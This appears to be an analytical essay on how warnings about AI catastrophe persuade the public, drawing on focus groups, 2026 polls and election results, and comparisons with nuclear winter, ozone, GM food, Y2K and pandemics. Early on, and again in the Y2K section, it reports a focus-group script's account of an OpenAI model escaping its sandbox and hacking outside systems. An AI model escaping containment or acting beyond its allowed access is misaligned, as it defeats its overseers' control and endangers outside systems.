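Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals used dials to record their reactions to a script. The first-round script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason for people to worry about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

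For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a story about an OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment, and hacked outside systems. Most of them had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that participants stopped dismissing future dangers as fearmongering.

Focus groups are small, and these had no control group. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction. An example could still plausibly persuade people who don't trust executives. The Antarctic ozone hole had a similar effect on the argument about CFCs, though a single escaped model is much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe than the hole was of ozone loss.

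Participants in the first round supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports similarly broad support in a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86% of whom wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Campaigners for moderate rules may therefore not need to convince the public that extinction is likely. Those who want a ban on superintelligence probably do, because a ban would also deprive people of the benefits they hope to get from superintelligence.

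### Insults remain untested

None of these researchers compared a polite warning with a hostile one, though Hou and colleagues did test one kind of wording. They gave another 718 people neutral explanations of AI systems, some of which described the systems in human terms, such as how they "think". This made little or no difference to people's views. The researchers conclude that what a text says about AI may matter more than its style, but describing a machine in human terms is very different from insulting a skeptic.

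Insults lowered a speaker's likability when the subject was vaccines, GM food or COVID-19, and there is no obvious reason AI should be an exception. An attack on an AI company might do less harm than an attack on a skeptic, because many people already distrust the companies. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a five-country survey in which 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. A documented charge that a company concealed an incident, for example, would also resemble the conflict-of-interest charges that worked in Barnes and colleagues' experiment.

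Scientists who work on AI may start with less goodwill than other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025), a study led by Dror Walter, found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. This could make AI scientists' warnings less credible, but people who think they are reckless may find it easy to believe that their work is dangerous.

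### Polls and elections

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

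Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a nearly identical figure of 63% for February. Opinion may still have changed, since 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, and 75% of those who gave an opinion thought AI was advancing too quickly.

The polls can't show whether combative warnings helped. By September, Americans had heard about polite open letters, accusations of murder, a firebombing, job losses and electricity bills, and no comparison group had heard only the polite letters. The question about pace also doesn't distinguish people worried about their jobs from people worried about extinction, since both would answer "too fast".

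In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly, but that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The safety groups' success could reflect which candidates they chose to support, how much they spent or a strong year for Democrats. Voters also rejected data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. Opponents had complained about bills, water and pollution, so these votes are poor evidence that people had accepted a warning about superintelligence.

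A clearer danger for people who warn about AI is that their cause could become identified with one political party. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) write that AI has not yet become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. Walter told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that Americans had not politicised AI, "at least not yet".

In a poll that ended in early June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of only five points. In the September poll that Labow reports, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans were worried about the pace, a gap of 22 points. The two polls used different questions and samples, so it isn't clear how much the gap grew. But if Democratic leaders make AI safety their own issue, Republicans may react against it, as they seem to have done with climate change. People who insult Republicans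 while warning about AI would make this more likely.

### How AI compares with the older cases

The table covers warnings that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Many of AI's other harms, such as fraud, are less disputed.

| | Nuclear winter | Ozone | GM food | Y2K | Pandemics | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts | Cooling plausible, severity disputed | Almost complete by the late 1980s | Strong, but against the health warning | On the fault, not its severity | On the general threat, not each outbreak | Divided |
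| Visible harm | None | Antarctic hole from 1985 | None shown from eating it | Small failures before 2000 | Illness and deaths | Incidents, but no catastrophe |
| Number of producers | A few governments | A few large companies | A few large seed companies | Almost everyone who used computers | None, if the origin is natural | A few leading companies |
| Available substitutes | Smaller arsenals | Yes, at once for spray cans | Conventional crops | Repaired software | None needed | Weaker AI, for some uses |
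| A forecast that can fail | Kuwait, 1991 | Arctic hole, 1992 | Harm in feeding studies | Failures on a fixed date | Swine flu, 1976 | Some dated forecasts, but extinction usually has no date |
| Organised opposition | Marshall Institute | Manufacturers, at first | Seed companies | Little | Some politicians and vaccine critics | Some companies, investors and political groups |
| Who gave the warning | Scientists | University chemists | Campaign groups | Programmers | Health officials | Researchers, campaigners and company heads |

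AI experts disagree widely about the size of the danger. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%. The average was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very large estimates. Even 5% would be alarming, but it is wrong for campaigners to say that science has settled the matter or for critics to say that no serious expert is worried.

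AI is the only one of these cases in which the heads of leading producers gave the warning early and kept building the product. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of frontier AI companies have now called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. People usually believe an admission that goes against the speaker's interests, as Congress did when the CFC industry's representative endorsed the ban. But AI executives who warn about their technology also advertise its power, and strict rules could hurt smaller rivals more than their own companies. This ambiguity may be one reason conservatives in the Engagious focus groups were unmoved.

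#### Nuclear winter

*Today's AI Threat*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay summarised by Stanford University, objects to the 2023 extinction statement's comparison between AI and nuclear war. It argues that AI is more like nuclear winter, because the damage would spread through global systems in uncertain and complex ways instead of arriving all at once. Its examples of such damage include disinformation, polarisation and the loss of a shared sense of reality.

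This is a useful correction for anyone who thinks AI must either kill everyone or be harmless. It does not refute the fear of a sudden loss of control, since AI could cause both gradual damage and a sudden disaster. The essay's comparison is also about how harm happens, not how to persuade people of it.

Sagan's experience is more relevant to persuasion. If later research suggests that AI is likely to cause terrible damage but not extinction, people who were told only that everyone will die may dismiss the danger, as Sagan's critics did after talk of a "nuclear autumn". People warning about AI can make this less likely by describing several possible outcomes.

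Two differences limit the comparison. First, nobody could test the prediction of a nuclear winter without a nuclear war, whereas researchers can study AI systems every day and learn from small failures. Second, Sagan's audience already feared nuclear weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and that millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. AI has no comparable disaster in its past.

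#### The ozone layer

A small number of companies build the most powerful AI, as a small number made CFCs, so governments know whom to regulate. The ozone assessments also show the value of involving industry scientists before demanding that their employers give something up. Seth Baum and colleagues drew lessons for AI from biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. They similarly found that efforts to reduce a global risk can depend on the cooperation of the people who stand to lose from them. They also found that a danger's severity is often not enough to make people act, which fits the poor ranking of extinction messages.

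The comparison with ozone fails partly because the most capable AI has no ready substitute. A shopper could replace a spray deodorant with a roll-on, but a company that wants the most capable AI won't be satisfied with a weaker model. Some developers also let anyone download their models, and no government can recall those copies. Scientists could measure chlorine and ozone over Antarctica, but they have no agreed way to measure how close an AI system is to escaping human control.

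#### Genetically modified food

European campaigners defeated GM crops by appealing to distrust of big companies, and opponents of AI could do the same, perhaps without convincing most experts. But costly rules on GM crops ended up favouring the largest corporations, and the same could happen with AI. Campaigners who combine warnings of extinction with complaints about jobs, copyright and electricity bills may gain allies, but an answer to one complaint can then look like an answer to all of them.

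Nobody can test the safety of a superintelligence that does not exist yet, so people who doubt AI companies' assurances are not rejecting a scientific consensus like the one on GM food.

European shoppers also gave up very little when they refused GM food, whereas many people find AI useful. And avoiding AI would not protect anyone from an AI catastrophe that began elsewhere. Some conservative men in the focus groups worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement.

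#### Y2K

If strict rules prevent an AI disaster, people may conclude that the danger was never real, as many did about the Y2K bug after 1 January 2000. Companies and regulators should therefore keep records of the dangerous behaviour they find and fix. The incident in the Engagious script suggests that such records could also persuade people beforehand.

Y2K was a much easier problem in other respects. Engineers knew what the fault was, how to correct it and when it would matter, and researchers know none of these things about superintelligence. A bank that ignored the bug would have damaged itself first, so it had a selfish reason to pay for repairs. An AI company that releases a risky model may earn the profits while everyone else shares the danger. Fear of their own losses persuaded many managers to repair their software, but it may not be enough to restrain AI companies.

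#### Pandemics

The dispute over COVID-19's origin offers the most direct lesson for how AI experts treat each other. Scientists in that dispute lost trust when their private doubts came out. The same could happen to AI researchers who call extinction "ridiculous" in public but worry about it in private, and to people who warn about AI but hide their uncertainty to sound more urgent.

Pandemics have also happened many times, so even people who think officials exaggerated the danger of swine flu know that a deadly virus can spread around the world. Epidemiologists can use past pandemics to estimate how often this happens. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, and someone who already thinks they are impossible may treat every year without a catastrophe as confirmation.

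Health officials needed hundreds of millions of people to wear masks or accept a vaccine, which made public trust essential. Rules for AI apply mainly to a few companies, so a government can enforce them even if many citizens doubt the warning or dislike the people who gave it. Trust would still matter if the rules had serious drawbacks, such as delaying medical advances or letting another country take the lead in AI.
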